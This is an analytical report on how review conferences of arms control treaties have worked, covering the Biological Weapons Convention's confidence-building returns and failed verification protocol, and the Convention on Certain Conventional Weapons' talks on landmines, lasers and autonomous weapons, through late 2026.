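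Developing states' clearest contribution was the nil form, a simplified format for reporting nothing to declare. Nigeria proposed it on 16 September and expected it to lead more states to take part. Meselson's paper that June had already recommended that states without relevant facilities still submit a declaration each year. The Latin American group asked for yearly declarations on defence programmes and on national measures to enforce the treaty, and both became part of the exchange, though in Canadian and British wording.

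Several developing states cared more about verification than confidence-building. Chile and Brazil wanted a separate group to study verification so that it would not be overlooked in the work on confidence-building, and Nigeria wanted experts to draft a verification regime. The conference set up a group of experts to examine possible verification measures.

Most of the states that wrote the 1991 proposals had not drafted the treaty. France is a particularly clear example, because it stayed out of the treaty in the 1970s and joined only in 1984. Britain is harder to classify, since the negotiation began with its proposal and it was one of the treaty's depositaries. States that had not controlled the treaty's text therefore did add to the regime in 1991. But these were mostly wealthy states with their own biological expertise, and many were American allies. Poorer states contributed one form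 and supported ideas that others turned into text.

The demand was also fairly easy for the drafting states to accept. The BWC applies the same rules to every party, so a new declaration burdened all of them equally and took no weapons from any state that was complying. At NPT reviews, by contrast, non-nuclear states were asking five governments to give up their arsenals. The more intrusive proposals of 1991 made much less progress. France proposed that states encourage visits by defence scientists to each other's facilities, and Hungary supported voluntary checks of declared sites. The final measures only encourage visits for joint research, in general terms.

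### Do states have to submit a return?

The 1991 declaration states that the parties "are to implement" the measures "on the basis of mutual cooperation". This wording is firmer than an invitation, but still only politically binding. The Soviet Union told the conference it was willing to make the measures politically or legally binding, and Yugoslavia also wanted stronger obligations.

No article of the convention requires a state to submit a return, so Iris Hunger and Nicolas Isla of Hamburg University overstate the legal position when they describe a state that fails to submit one as being in "technical non-compliance" with the convention, in UNIDIR's *Toward a Stronger BTWC* (2006). Someone could argue that a government that never submits a return is failing to cooperate under Article V, but that article concerns solving problems that have arisen, and a lack of returns is not obviously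 such a problem.

In practice, a state that submits nothing suffers no consequences. Hunger and Isla point out that the United Nations could not ask for missing returns because the parties had never given it a mandate to collect them. It could only copy and distribute the returns it received.

Fewer states also agreed to the measures than "consensus" suggests. Some 40 parties missed the 1986 conference, and at least 37 missed the one in 1991. In its 1991 declaration, the conference appealed to the absent parties to carry out the measures, which was all it could do. A small state without a delegation in Geneva could thus acquire a yearly reporting task it had not helped design.

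### How many states take part

Hunger and Isla counted the returns for each year from 1987 to 2005. The table shows their counts, the number of parties, and the shares calculated from the two. The party totals for 2001–2005 come from another article in the same UNIDIR volume.

| Year | Returns | Parties | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 19 | 103 (in 1986) | 18% |
| 1991 | 41 | More than 115 | About 35% |
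| 2001 | 39 | 144 | 27% |
| 2002 | 41 | 146 | 28% |
| 2003 | 33 | 151 | 22% |
| 2004 | 43 | 153 | 28% |
| 2005 | 50 | 155 | 32% |

The number of states taking part was 23, 21 and 31 in 1988 to 1990, and 38, 39, 43 and 51 in 1992 to 1995. It reached 53 in 1996, then fell to 46, 41 and 38 before rising to 41 in 2000. Hunger and Isla note that in 1996 states expected a verification agreement soon. That would help explain the 1996 peak, because governments preparing for compulsory declarations had a reason to practise. Participation has since risen to roughly half of the parties in the early 2020s.

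The nil form did not bring the jump in returns that its supporters had hoped for. States submitted 41 returns in 1991, before the form was available, and 38 the following year. The number of states that had taken part at least once rose from 50 in 1991 to 93 in 2005, but about 40% of the parties had still never submitted anything.

Between 1996 and 2005, almost all Western states and four-fifths of Eastern European ones submitted at least one return, but only a third of Non-Aligned Movement states did. Only eight countries submitted returns every year from 1987 to 2005: Canada, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Russia, Spain and the United States. Some strong supporters of the treaty were careless too. Britain missed 2001, Sweden missed 2002 and 2003, and Japan did not submit its 1994 and 1996 returns until 1998.

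Both drafting states are among the eight. Canada and Finland, which wrote several of the 1991 proposals, did what they had asked other states to do. Nigeria, which proposed the nil form, had not submitted any returns by 2005.

### What the returns reveal

Hunger and Isla also examined the contents of the returns, using data Hunger had compiled for the years up to 2003. They looked at which facilities and programmes states had declared and whether the states had answered all the questions. They did not check the answers against other sources, so their work can show that a return is incomplete but not that it is false.

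They consider the declarations on biological defence the most useful, because defensive research is often the closest to weapons work. Twelve states declared a defence programme in 1992 and 21 did so in 2003, which suggests that such programmes were spreading. The declarations also showed where some sensitive sites were. Between 1994 and 2003, 22 states declared 57 laboratories with the highest level of containment, though the number in existence fell from 43 to 32. States declared nearly 300 vaccine plants between 1992 and 2003. Five of the plants still active in 2003 made smallpox vaccine.

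The returns have substantial gaps. Spain left out the funding of its defence facilities, and Italy listed vaccine plants without naming the diseases they covered. Some questions were unclear. Governments disagreed about whether the number of staff at a defence facility should include contractors, who were counted in a separate question. When a state stopped submitting returns, as India did after its only one in 1997, other governments could not know whether the old information was still correct.

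Hunger and Isla's list of missing subjects includes animal vaccines, research on aerosols and the vaccination of soldiers. The parties had considered all three in 1991, when Canada and Finland proposed declaring plants that made animal vaccines, Canada also asked about facilities that studied aerosols, and France, Finland and Hungary suggested declaring military vaccination programmes. Hunger and Isla also thought some of the measures the parties adopted were of little use, including the form on scientific contacts and the routine figures on disease.

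A bigger weakness is that a government can submit a complete but dishonest return. The Soviet Union took part from the first year while running a large secret weapons programme. According to Meselson, it declared the military centre at Sverdlovsk that the United States suspected, but the Americans complained that it had omitted other suspect facilities. The declaration was useful because it gave them something specific to dispute, but they needed their own intelligence to do so. Most parties have no such intelligence, so a return mainly shows them what another government is willing to declare.

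Outside researchers could have done some of the checking, but most returns were not public. SIPRI obtained access to the first three rounds for a study. Australia, Britain and the United States later published some of their returns. Other governments insisted that the information was for official use only, although the parties had never agreed to that restriction.

Finland, one of the most reliable participants, told a special conference of the parties in 1994 that the measures had strengthened the convention but that further steps were needed, according to the United Nations. This seems fair, since the returns made some lawful activity more visible and gave other governments a basis for questions, but could not show that a state was complying.

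### Why many developing states do not submit

The usual explanation is a lack of capacity. Filling in the forms can require information from health, agriculture, defence and trade ministries and from private companies, and a small government may have nobody responsible for collecting it. Hunger and Isla recommend clearer questions, more tick-boxes, regional workshops and technical help. Canada had already written a guide to completing the forms.

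The standard reply is that a state with no relevant laboratories can tick a few boxes on the nil form. Such a return still has some value because it records a government's statement, which other parties can compare with later evidence. Lack of capacity also only partly explains why states fail to submit returns. Cuba and Uzbekistan submitted them every year from 2001 to 2005, while Singapore, which had far more money and a growing biotechnology industry, had never submitted one. Nigeria evidently understood the nil form but did not use it.

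Many governments may have seen little benefit in submitting returns. The United Nations circulated the returns to the parties without translating or analysing them, so a health ministry that completed the forms received a stack of technical papers, some in languages its staff could not read. Large governments with specialists and intelligence agencies could get far more from the same papers, and the states best able to use them were mostly those that had designed the exchange.

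Non-aligned governments have also raised a political objection, often arguing that voluntary declarations are no substitute for binding verification. Some want more help with peaceful biotechnology before they accept further duties. This could explain why a government supports the convention but ignores the forms. Hunger and Isla take the opposing view that refusing to submit weakens the parties' only regular source of information without bringing verification any closer. They argue for improving the measures because nothing stronger was likely to be agreed soon. However, their article covers obstacles in general and does not report the reasons non-participating governments gave, so it does not show which explanation matters most.

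Later reviews have dealt mainly with the practical problems. In 2006, according to UNODA, the parties agreed to simplify how states submit returns and how the United Nations distributes them. Pearson and Sims note in *The BTWC Seventh Review Conference* that by 2011 the convention's small secretariat was reporting each year which states had submitted each form. Hunger and Isla had recommended a similar yearly list of participants as a mild form of pressure.

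The forms did not change for twenty years. BWPP's *Committee of the Whole* (2011) reports that Paul Wilson, an Australian diplomat, led consultations on them at the 2011 review. The parties then revised several forms and dropped the one on scientific contacts, but they kept the submission of returns as a political commitment. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that confidence-building and transparency were still among seven topics before the convention's working group when it met in August 2026.

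## Why have Biological Weapons Convention reviews not produced verification?

The BWC's parties have made one serious attempt to add binding declarations and inspections to the treaty. The 1991 review conference started the process, and the United States rejected the resulting draft in 2001. The parties adopt texts by consensus, so the other governments could not overrule the United States, and later reviews produced only yearly discussions and a very small office. A working group set up in 2022 has put verification back on the agenda, but its last scheduled session is in December 2026, and its draft report would only refer the subject to another group.

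### The study of verification measures

At the 1991 review, European and many non-aligned governments wanted inspections like those negotiators were then writing into the Chemical Weapons Convention. President George H. W. Bush's administration doubted that inspectors could verify a ban on biological weapons. A government can destroy a small stock before inspectors arrive and grow another after they leave, using equipment that also has peaceful uses. As a compromise, the conference asked government experts to study possible measures from a scientific and technical standpoint, but gave them no authority to negotiate.

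The conference also decided that a majority of the parties could call a special conference to consider the experts' report, so the United States could not veto that meeting.

The experts, known as VEREX, met four times in 1992 and 1993 under Tibor Tóth, a Hungarian diplomat. They assessed 21 measures. Some, such as satellite images and surveys of scientific publications, required no access to a country's territory. Others involved sending people to a site to examine equipment, interview staff or take samples. They concluded that no single measure would be enough, but that several could increase confidence in compliance, particularly in combination. They did not claim that inspectors would always detect a violation, so supporters and sceptics of verification could both cite the report.

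### The Special Conference and the draft protocol

A majority of the parties asked for the special conference, which met in Geneva in September 1994. The Clinton administration, by then in office, was willing to negotiate a binding instrument, although it preferred to talk about transparency rather than verification. The conference created the Ad Hoc Group, open to all parties, to draft the instrument.

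The group's mandate covered definitions, confidence-building measures, measures to promote compliance, and Article X of the BWC, which non-aligned states had insisted on including. Article X, as the BWC Working Group quotes it, gives parties the right to take part in the "fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful purposes.

The Ad Hoc Group held 24 sessions between January 1995 and August 2001. In March 2001 Tóth, who also chaired this group, issued a compromise text of about 200 pages. The text would have required each state to declare its biological defence programmes, highest-containment laboratories and certain other facilities every year. A new international organisation would have sent staff to visit declared sites, some of them chosen at random, and would have investigated suspected violations at a party's request.

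### The American objections

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that his government could not support the draft and that no amendment would make it acceptable. He had three main objections. Declarations and visits would not catch a government hiding a weapons programme, since it could do the illegal work at an undeclared site. Visits could expose American defence research and drug companies' trade secrets. The provisions on cooperation could weaken export controls, especially those of the Australia Group, an informal arrangement through which mostly Western states coordinate limits on sales of dangerous organisms and related equipment.

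The Soviet Union's secret programme had shown that the first objection had merit. Supporters of the protocol did not expect routine visits to uncover a hidden stockpile, but they thought compulsory declarations would give other governments something to check and the possibility of an investigation would make cheating riskier.

Negotiators had also let host governments control much of what visitors saw, partly to meet American concerns about secrecy. This made the visits less likely to reveal either a weapon or a trade secret, so the objection that they would miss weapons weakened the objection that they would expose trade secrets. The concern about defence research was easier to understand. In September 2001 the American press disclosed that US agencies had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and had planned to make a more dangerous strain of anthrax. Washington regarded this work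 as defensive and therefore legal, but foreign inspectors might not have agreed.

### The non-aligned and European positions

Many non-aligned governments had never considered making biological weapons and gained little from promising not to, so Article X was an important part of the bargain for them. They wanted the protocol to include firm commitments on sharing technology, and several, including Iran, Cuba and Pakistan, wanted an end to export restrictions on countries that were parties to the BWC. They argued that a state that accepted inspections should not also have to satisfy a private group of exporters. The exporters replied that inspections could not prove a buyer was honest, so they still needed to be able to refuse suspicious sales.

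This dispute is still unresolved. *BWC Article X* (2025) points out that, without a protocol, each party decides for itself what Article X covers and what counts as compliance. According to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025), some governments consider economic sanctions and refusals of export licences incompatible with the article, while others stress how hard it is to control materials with both peaceful and military uses.

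European Union members strongly supported declarations and visits and were ready to accept Tóth's text as the basis for a final agreement. They generally thought an imperfect protocol was better than none. But they all belonged to the Australia Group, so they agreed with the United States about keeping export controls.

The group might not have reached agreement even without the American rejection. In the spring of 2001, China, Iran, Pakistan and several others refused to let Tóth's compromise replace the older negotiating text, which still contained their own proposals. They might have given way in the last weeks or blocked the protocol themselves, but after the American announcement they no longer had to choose.

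### The suspended review

The fifth review conference opened on 19 November 2001, after letters containing anthrax had killed four people in the United States. The American delegation began by accusing several countries by name of having biological weapons programmes. Delegates still agreed on most of a final declaration. Then, on the last day, the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate and holding yearly meetings instead. Its European allies complained that they had received no warning. With no prospect of agreement, the parties suspended the conference for a year.

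When the states parties reconvened in November 2002, they neither revived nor abolished the Ad Hoc Group, and its mandate still formally exists. The 2022 review conference said that its new working group does not "supersede, supplant or change" the older one.

### Starting a negotiation and finishing it

The majority rule applied only to calling the Special Conference. The 1991 study, the 1994 mandate and the protocol all needed consensus. The United States doubted that verification could work but accepted the study, because a technical report committed it to nothing and refusing one would have been awkward. Non-drafting states and European allies could therefore start work that a drafting state did not want, as long as each step demanded little of that state. A finished protocol would have brought inspectors to American laboratories, and the United States was willing to accept the embarrassment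 of refusing it to prevent that.

The change of government in Washington also helped. If the Bush administration had still been in office in 1994, a majority could have called the Special Conference, but the United States could have blocked agreement on a negotiating mandate. The case shows that a review can start a negotiation that a drafting state does not want, but not one to which it formally objects.

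The other parties could have tried to adopt the protocol without the United States, for example by taking it to the UN General Assembly, as Australia did with the nuclear test-ban treaty in 1996, but none of them tried. An inspection system that left out the largest biotechnology industry and one of the largest defence programmes would have been much less useful, and European governments were unwilling to build one over their main ally's objections.

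### Yearly meetings and a small office

The United States had indicated in 2002 that it would prefer no further meetings until the next review in 2006. The resumed conference nevertheless agreed on yearly meetings from 2003 to 2005, on subjects such as national laws, the security of dangerous organisms and codes of conduct for scientists. The parties could discuss these but left any decisions to the next review conference.

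Later reviews kept the basic arrangement. In 2007, experts met for a week in August, ahead of a week-long meeting of the parties in December (BWC Meeting of Experts, *Draft Report of the Meeting of Experts*, 2007). In 2011, the conference president presented a draft that fitted new working groups into the existing programme "with minimal change" (UN Geneva, *Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference notes report*, 2011). For 2018 to 2020, the parties divided the expert work among five meetings a year. One of them, a one-day meeting, dealt with strengthening the convention's institutions (BWC Meeting of Experts, 2019).

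When the parties could not agree on a full programme at the 2016 review, they made an exception and authorised the 2017 yearly meeting to settle it, which it did. Yearly meetings can evidently take decisions when a review conference gives them the power, but some governments do not want that power to be permanent.

The *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (BWC Meeting of States Parties, 2025) records that the parties planned a three-day meeting each year from 2023 to 2026. CBW Events reports that the parties failed to hold any substantive discussion at the first two.

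The Implementation Support Unit, which the 2006 review created, has been more durable. It organises meetings, circulates the yearly declarations and helps governments complete them, but it cannot inspect laboratories or demand explanations. The parties gave it extra tasks in 2011 and a fourth post in 2022, though only until 2027. The working group's draft report of October 2025 would make that post permanent and add three more, for a total of seven staff for a treaty with 189 parties.

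### The working group set up in 2022

Leonardo Bencini, an Italian diplomat, chaired the ninth review conference, held nine months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The conference created a working group, open to all parties, to recommend ways of strengthening the convention, "including possible legally-binding measures". The group's seven subjects include compliance and verification. In a statement reposted by EIN Presswire as *The Ninth Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference*, the United States called the outcome a step forward, although it lacked some improvements the country had proposed.

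The conference also asked the group to design two permanent bodies, called "mechanisms". One would support cooperation under Article X, and the other would advise the parties on new science. According to CBW Events, the promise of the cooperation mechanism was key to consensus in 2022. At the August 2026 session, delegates reordered paragraphs so that the texts on the two mechanisms would mirror each other. Each side can therefore delay the mechanism the other wants until it gets its own.

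The parties gave the group 60 days of substantive meetings over four years and urged it to finish before the end of 2025. In 2024 many governments hoped to adopt the two mechanisms early, at a special conference in 2025. Russia stopped the plan near the end of the December 2024 session by interpreting the group's mandate in a way that supporters of the conference rejected. Thirty-nine states, most of them European but also including the United States, Japan and South Korea, replied with a paper setting out their own reading of the mandate.

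The procedure used to call the 1994 conference still exists, so a majority of the parties, 94 of the 187 at the time, could have requested another. But Russia could have blocked agreement once the conference met, so there was little reason to call one.

The group then missed its target date. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) reports that the December 2025 session ended without a final report and that the group arranged to meet again in February. During that session, CBW Events (2025) also described an unnamed delegation whose conduct left an observer in the room unable to tell whether it was paying careful attention to the text or trying to use up the remaining time.

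### What blocks agreement

By the end of the August 2026 session, 93.5 per cent of the report's text had formal or informal approval, according to a support unit calculation cited in CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). This figure is a poor measure of how close the parties are to a deal, because any of them can still reject the whole report, in which case nobody has to honour the paragraphs already agreed. The remaining text also includes several of the most important questions.

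| Subject | The disagreement | Position after August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly meetings | Whether they may take decisions or must leave them to review conferences | Set aside for later talks |
| New bodies | Whether they must always act by consensus | Set aside for later talks |
| Verification | Whether every measure must be legally binding | Most of the mandate for further study agreed |
| Sanctions and export controls | Whether limits on trade between parties breach Article X | Partly agreed |
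| Money for cooperation | Whether donors that are not parties, such as the EU, may contribute | Not agreed |
| Scientific advisers | How to ensure balance between regions and between men and women | Not agreed |

The dispute about consensus affects all the others. CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026) reports that some delegations see consensus as the foundation of multilateral diplomacy, while others worry that it gives every state a veto over any change. If the new bodies also need consensus for each decision, a single government could block all their work even after the parties have agreed to create them.

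Russia has insisted most clearly on consensus, and it also asks for the most ambitious result. In September 2026 its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, called for a legally binding protocol with an effective verification mechanism, according to Novosti's *LAVROV UPOZORIO*. Many non-aligned states have long wanted a binding protocol, so the demand may be sincere. But a government that wanted no inspections could make the same demand at little risk, because the United States could block it under consensus. Insisting that every measure be binding also rules out smaller voluntary steps that might be easier to agree on.

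The United States has remained cautious. In August 2026 it raised questions about the words "legally-binding" in the text on verification. A year earlier, President Trump had told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead work on an artificial intelligence system to verify compliance with the BWC. The United States and Germany held an event on such tools during the August session. The event description, published by UNODA, distinguishes practical near-term uses from larger ones that need better models and more data. Much of that data would presumably have to come from governments, which again raises the question of whether declarations should be compulsory.

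Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports and has followed BWC meetings for two decades, identifies Iran and Russia as the two delegations that have raised objections in recent sessions. He believes, partly from private conversations with delegates, that just a few delegations are holding up the work. His daily reports suggest that the United States is one of them. CBW Events records that the United States alone opposed a compromise on selecting scientific experts, and that it objected to donors from outside the treaty when every other speaker favoured them.

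States divided differently over Article X. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, India's delegate said the small group negotiating this text had the United States, France, Australia, Italy and Germany on one side, and Cuba, Iran, Belarus and China on the other. They could not agree whether a cooperation body "may", "should" or "will" write a report on its work. The wording matters because a regular report could give importing countries an official record of whether the promised help had arrived. India thought the draft had brought the sides closer but left some differences unresolved.

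Poorer states have influenced some of these talks. Thirty-three experts from developing countries attended in August, sponsored by the EU and several governments. Uganda's delegate argued that a scientific panel should not discuss outbreaks without people from the regions that suffer them, and Panama, Cuba and Togo also defended balanced membership. But much of the bargaining took place in several small groups at once, and some delegations had only one person available. Even Australia said it could not follow every group and was seeing one compromise for the first time.

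### Prospects for the tenth review

The working group's final session will run from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*. The yearly meeting of the parties will follow from 14 to 16 December and will choose the dates of the tenth review conference, due in 2027.

Under the October 2025 draft, agreement in December would create another working group to develop compliance and verification measures, but not verification itself. The group would examine compulsory declarations, visits, investigations and a possible new organisation, much the same subjects as VEREX and the Ad Hoc Group covered in the 1990s. It would work by consensus and report to the eleventh review, expected in 2032, unless the parties called a special conference sooner. The mechanisms for science and cooperation could start earlier. The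 current working group's Brazilian chair, Frederico Meyer, wants the 2027 review to put some decisions into effect immediately rather than leave them for another five years.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes progress on the scientific mechanism but leaves open whether the group can finish on time. Five days may be enough, since governments often save their concessions for the end. However, the unsettled questions make a reduced package more likely than a complete one. The scientific mechanism looks easiest to agree on by itself, but developing states have little reason to approve it without the cooperation mechanism.

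If the group fails, the tenth review will have much less to work with. Bencini warned in August that the process risked "imploding" and that the parties would not repeat the past four years' work. He has a stake in the group because he was president of the 2022 conference, but Guthrie also expects many governments to refuse to pay for another long process that might produce nothing.

Some individual delegates have begun to discuss moving part of the work to the Geneva Protocol of 1925. Because that treaty bans the use of biological weapons, its parties could plausibly develop ways to investigate alleged attacks. The Protocol has no equivalent of the Convention's Article X, so negotiators could avoid the dispute over trade and technology. But many non-aligned states would then lose the main thing they have been asking for in return.

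## What do reviews of other arms treaties show?

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have used review conferences to adopt new binding prohibitions, which no NPT or BWC review has done. The CCW restricts weapons that cause needless suffering or cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. Governments negotiated it in 1979 and 1980 at a UN conference open to every state, so its legitimacy was less in doubt at the start than the NPT's.

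### A treaty built to grow

Most of the convention's main text is procedural. The limits on weapons are in separate protocols, and a state joining the convention must accept at least two of them. Article 8 lets a review conference amend existing protocols and add new ones. The United Nations draft declaration for the 2006 review accordingly gives the conference two tasks, reviewing how the convention works and considering "proposals for additional protocols".

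A new protocol binds only the states that ratify it. A government that dislikes a protocol can therefore let the conference adopt it and then not ratify it, so it has less reason to use its veto.

### Lasers, mines and civil wars

Any party could request the first review if ten years had passed without a conference. France did so in 1993, under pressure from aid groups treating people injured by landmines.

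The conference opened in Vienna in September 1995 and agreed first on lasers. Sweden and Switzerland had proposed a ban on blinding weapons at a Red Cross conference in 1986, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) then spent several years gathering medical and military evidence. The United States was developing military lasers and opposed a ban until September 1995, when the Pentagon announced that it would not use lasers designed to blind people permanently. The parties adopted a protocol on 13 October. It bans the use and transfer of such lasers but allows those that measure distance or guide bombs, even if they sometimes blind someone. Armies gave up little under the ban because they relied on the permitted lasers and had hardly begun to use the prohibited ones.

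Mines were harder to agree on because many armies had millions of them. Delegates failed to agree in Vienna and needed two more sessions in Geneva, the last ending on 3 May 1996. The new rules also cover civil wars. They require anti-personnel mines to be detectable, and those laid outside fenced and monitored areas must destroy or deactivate themselves. China and Russia, which had large stocks of older mines, obtained the right to delay the most expensive changes for up to nine years. Some forty governments had wanted a complete ban. Canada invited them to pursue one elsewhere, and in 1997 they and many others adopted the Mine Ban Convention without the United States, Russia or China.

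The 2001 review extended the rest of the convention to civil wars. The United States proposed this and the ICRC supported it. The same conference authorised work on unexploded munitions, which led to another protocol in 2003.

Western governments and the ICRC led most of these changes, and the states that wrote the BWC's confidence-building measures were likewise mostly wealthy. Cambodia and Afghanistan, two of the countries with the most mines, had not yet joined when the parties rewrote the rules on mines.

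Later reviews were less productive. In 2006 the parties would not agree to negotiate a ban on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, so Norway started separate talks that produced a treaty in 2008. At the 2011 review, the United States and other large producers supported a weaker protocol that would have let them keep many of these weapons. About fifty states refused because most had already accepted the stricter treaty and feared that the protocol would undermine it. The consensus rule protected them by letting them block the protocol, since they preferred no new text to a weak one and had the 2008 treaty as an alternative.

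### Autonomous weapons before the 2026 review

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets using sensor readings, without a human choosing each target. CCW parties began discussing them in 2014, and the 2016 review created an expert group open to all states, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The parties have to renew the group's temporary mandates. The 2021 review ended without a deal. Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021) reports that Russia, India and the United States doubted the need for a treaty.

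In 2023 the parties gave the experts a more specific task, to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". The chair told a United Nations preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes this report as heavily diluted. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours editing the draft and removed a requirement that a person check AI-identified targets before a strike.

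Support for negotiations was growing at the same time. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a campaign paper, counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and more than 70 ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. In October, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted for negotiations on rules. The five opponents were the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. Nine states, including China, abstained.

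### The dispute over observers

The seventh review conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 under a Swiss president, Julien Thöni. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day because it wanted to restrict when observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, could speak. The EU had often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine.

In *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty talks* (2026), Magnus Løvold reports that Russia had tried the tactic the week before at two yearly meetings, on mines and on unexploded munitions, and that both ended without adopting their agendas. Russia wanted to confine observers to a slot at the end of the day and to stop them all from speaking if any party complained that one was being political. Ireland called this "a prospective veto" over what observers could say. The United States, Britain and Panama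 also objected.

Delegates moved into closed meetings and eventually discussed autonomous weapons, but they never reviewed how states were applying the existing protocols. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, regretted this at a time of growing conflict and civilian casualties. The missed review mattered most to states whose people face mines and unexploded bombs, because it was their scheduled chance to question the governments responsible.

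### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). A clear majority of the parties supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, while about a dozen wanted to finish within a year. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) reports that campaigners had also asked for the shorter deadline.

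The most detailed account of the bargaining is Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. By Thursday evening, delegates had bracketed every operative part of the proposal to show it was not agreed. On Friday somebody suggested a "framework protocol", a term nobody could fully explain. The majority then gave up the word "protocol" in stages and settled for "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".

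At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text still included the word "negotiate" and a promise of "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia had said it had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind, and it reportedly rejected both phrases. By half past three, delegates had removed them.

Under the final mandate, the parties are to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over two years. The expert group will also recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, Thöni told reporters that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", which supports this part of Løvold's account.

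Accounts differ on how far other governments shared Russia's position. Løvold blames the United States as well. Diplomats quoted in a Guardian report, as summarised by RBC-Ukraine, accused Russia of deliberately wasting time but thought the Americans were looking for a text everyone could accept. The same report lists South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany as preferring a non-binding agreement. France and Germany are surprising inclusions because a United Nations (2025) working paper names both among the states behind a joint statement on moving to negotiations. The list may still be right, since a government can be ready to negotiate and want a non-binding result.

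Nakamitsu called the outcome a "significant achievement", but campaigners called it a failure. Under the 2023 mandate the experts drafted elements of an instrument, and they will now draft the instrument itself, which is a small advance. But the mandate no longer specifies that the instrument will prohibit anything, and Russia and the United States can still block it in 2028. Russia could have stayed out of any protocol, but it stopped others from beginning to negotiate one, probably because a protocol would have set a standard for judging weapons that Russia is accused of already using in Ukraine.

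### The option of a majority vote

Article 8 of the CCW lets parties avoid part of this veto. Any party can propose a new protocol in writing, and the UN Secretary-General must convene a negotiating conference if a majority agrees. Stop Killer Robots calculates that this takes 65 of the 128 parties. It counts 66 that have said they are ready to negotiate, one more than needed.

Even then, they would only have obtained a conference. Article 8 requires new protocols to be adopted in the same manner as the convention. Governments adopted the convention without a vote in 1980, so Russia could argue that it has a veto. Supporters could reply that the article does not mention consensus. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, whom Løvold quotes, says that consensus in the CCW has "gradually shifted from an aspiration to a requirement". States at a conference open to all might return to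 voting, but probably only if they were prepared to continue without Russia and the United States.

For governments prepared to do that, separate talks like those on mines and cluster munitions may be simpler. Before the review opened, the head of the Norwegian Red Cross urged Norway to prepare such talks. They would also be open to countries that have not joined the CCW. Egypt, which has signed the convention but never ratified it, protested on the last day that the new process would exclude several such states, according to RBC-Ukraine.

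### Two treaties whose reviews lapsed

The Environmental Modification Convention of 1977 bans hostile uses of environmental change, such as altering the weather or triggering earthquakes. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts, as they had for the NPT. Their text covers only effects that are "widespread, long-lasting or severe", and Mexico objected that this seemed to permit lesser damage. The General Assembly approved the convention by 96 votes to 8, with 30 abstentions, a much weaker endorsement than the BWC had received.

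The parties to the Environmental Modification Convention reviewed it in 1984 and 1992. At the second review, they agreed that the ban covers herbicides if a state uses them to upset a region's ecology on a sufficient scale. This answered a question raised by the American use of defoliants in Vietnam, but it did not lower the treaty's threshold for harm. The parties have not met since 1992.

The review clause makes it unusually easy for a small group of states to obtain a conference. If ten years pass without one, the UN Secretary-General must ask the parties whether they want one, and ten positive replies are enough to convene it. Evidently fewer than ten have wanted it, so the drafting states cannot be blamed for the lapse in conferences. The other parties lost a regular opportunity to challenge the threshold and to discuss newer techniques, such as reflecting sunlight to cool the planet.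 But no state is known to have used environmental modification in war since 1977, and small foreign ministries had more urgent meetings to attend.

The Seabed Treaty of 1971 bans placing nuclear weapons on the ocean floor more than twelve miles from the coast. It too began as an American and Soviet draft, though the two governments revised it several times after coastal states raised concerns about their rights and about inspection. The parties held review conferences in 1977, 1983 and 1989. Each conference could decide by majority whether to hold another, and the parties have held none since 1989.

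The lapse in Seabed Treaty reviews also did little harm, because the superpowers had no serious plans to put missiles on the seabed and already had submarines that were harder to find. The main loss was a promise in Article V to keep negotiating on a wider ban on seabed arms. Without a review, non-drafting states have no set occasion to ask what became of that promise, or how the treaty applies to underwater drones.

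### The treaty with no review clause

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit but not conventional ones. The United States and the Soviet Union each wrote a draft, and a UN committee on the peaceful uses of space combined them into a single text. The treaty has no review conference, but any party can propose amendments.

States that had not drafted the treaty could pursue their interests in other bodies. The same UN committee, which has since grown to more than a hundred members, produced four more space treaties between 1968 and 1979. In 1976 a group of equatorial countries, including Colombia, Indonesia and Kenya, claimed rights over the orbit above them where communications satellites stay fixed over one point. Other governments rejected the claim. But developing countries kept pressing the issue in the International Telecommunication Union, which manages satellite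 positions and radio frequencies, and in 1988 it reserved a position in that orbit for every country. This was a more concrete gain than most NPT reviews have given them, and they won it in a body whose rules the space powers needed to prevent interference between their own satellites.

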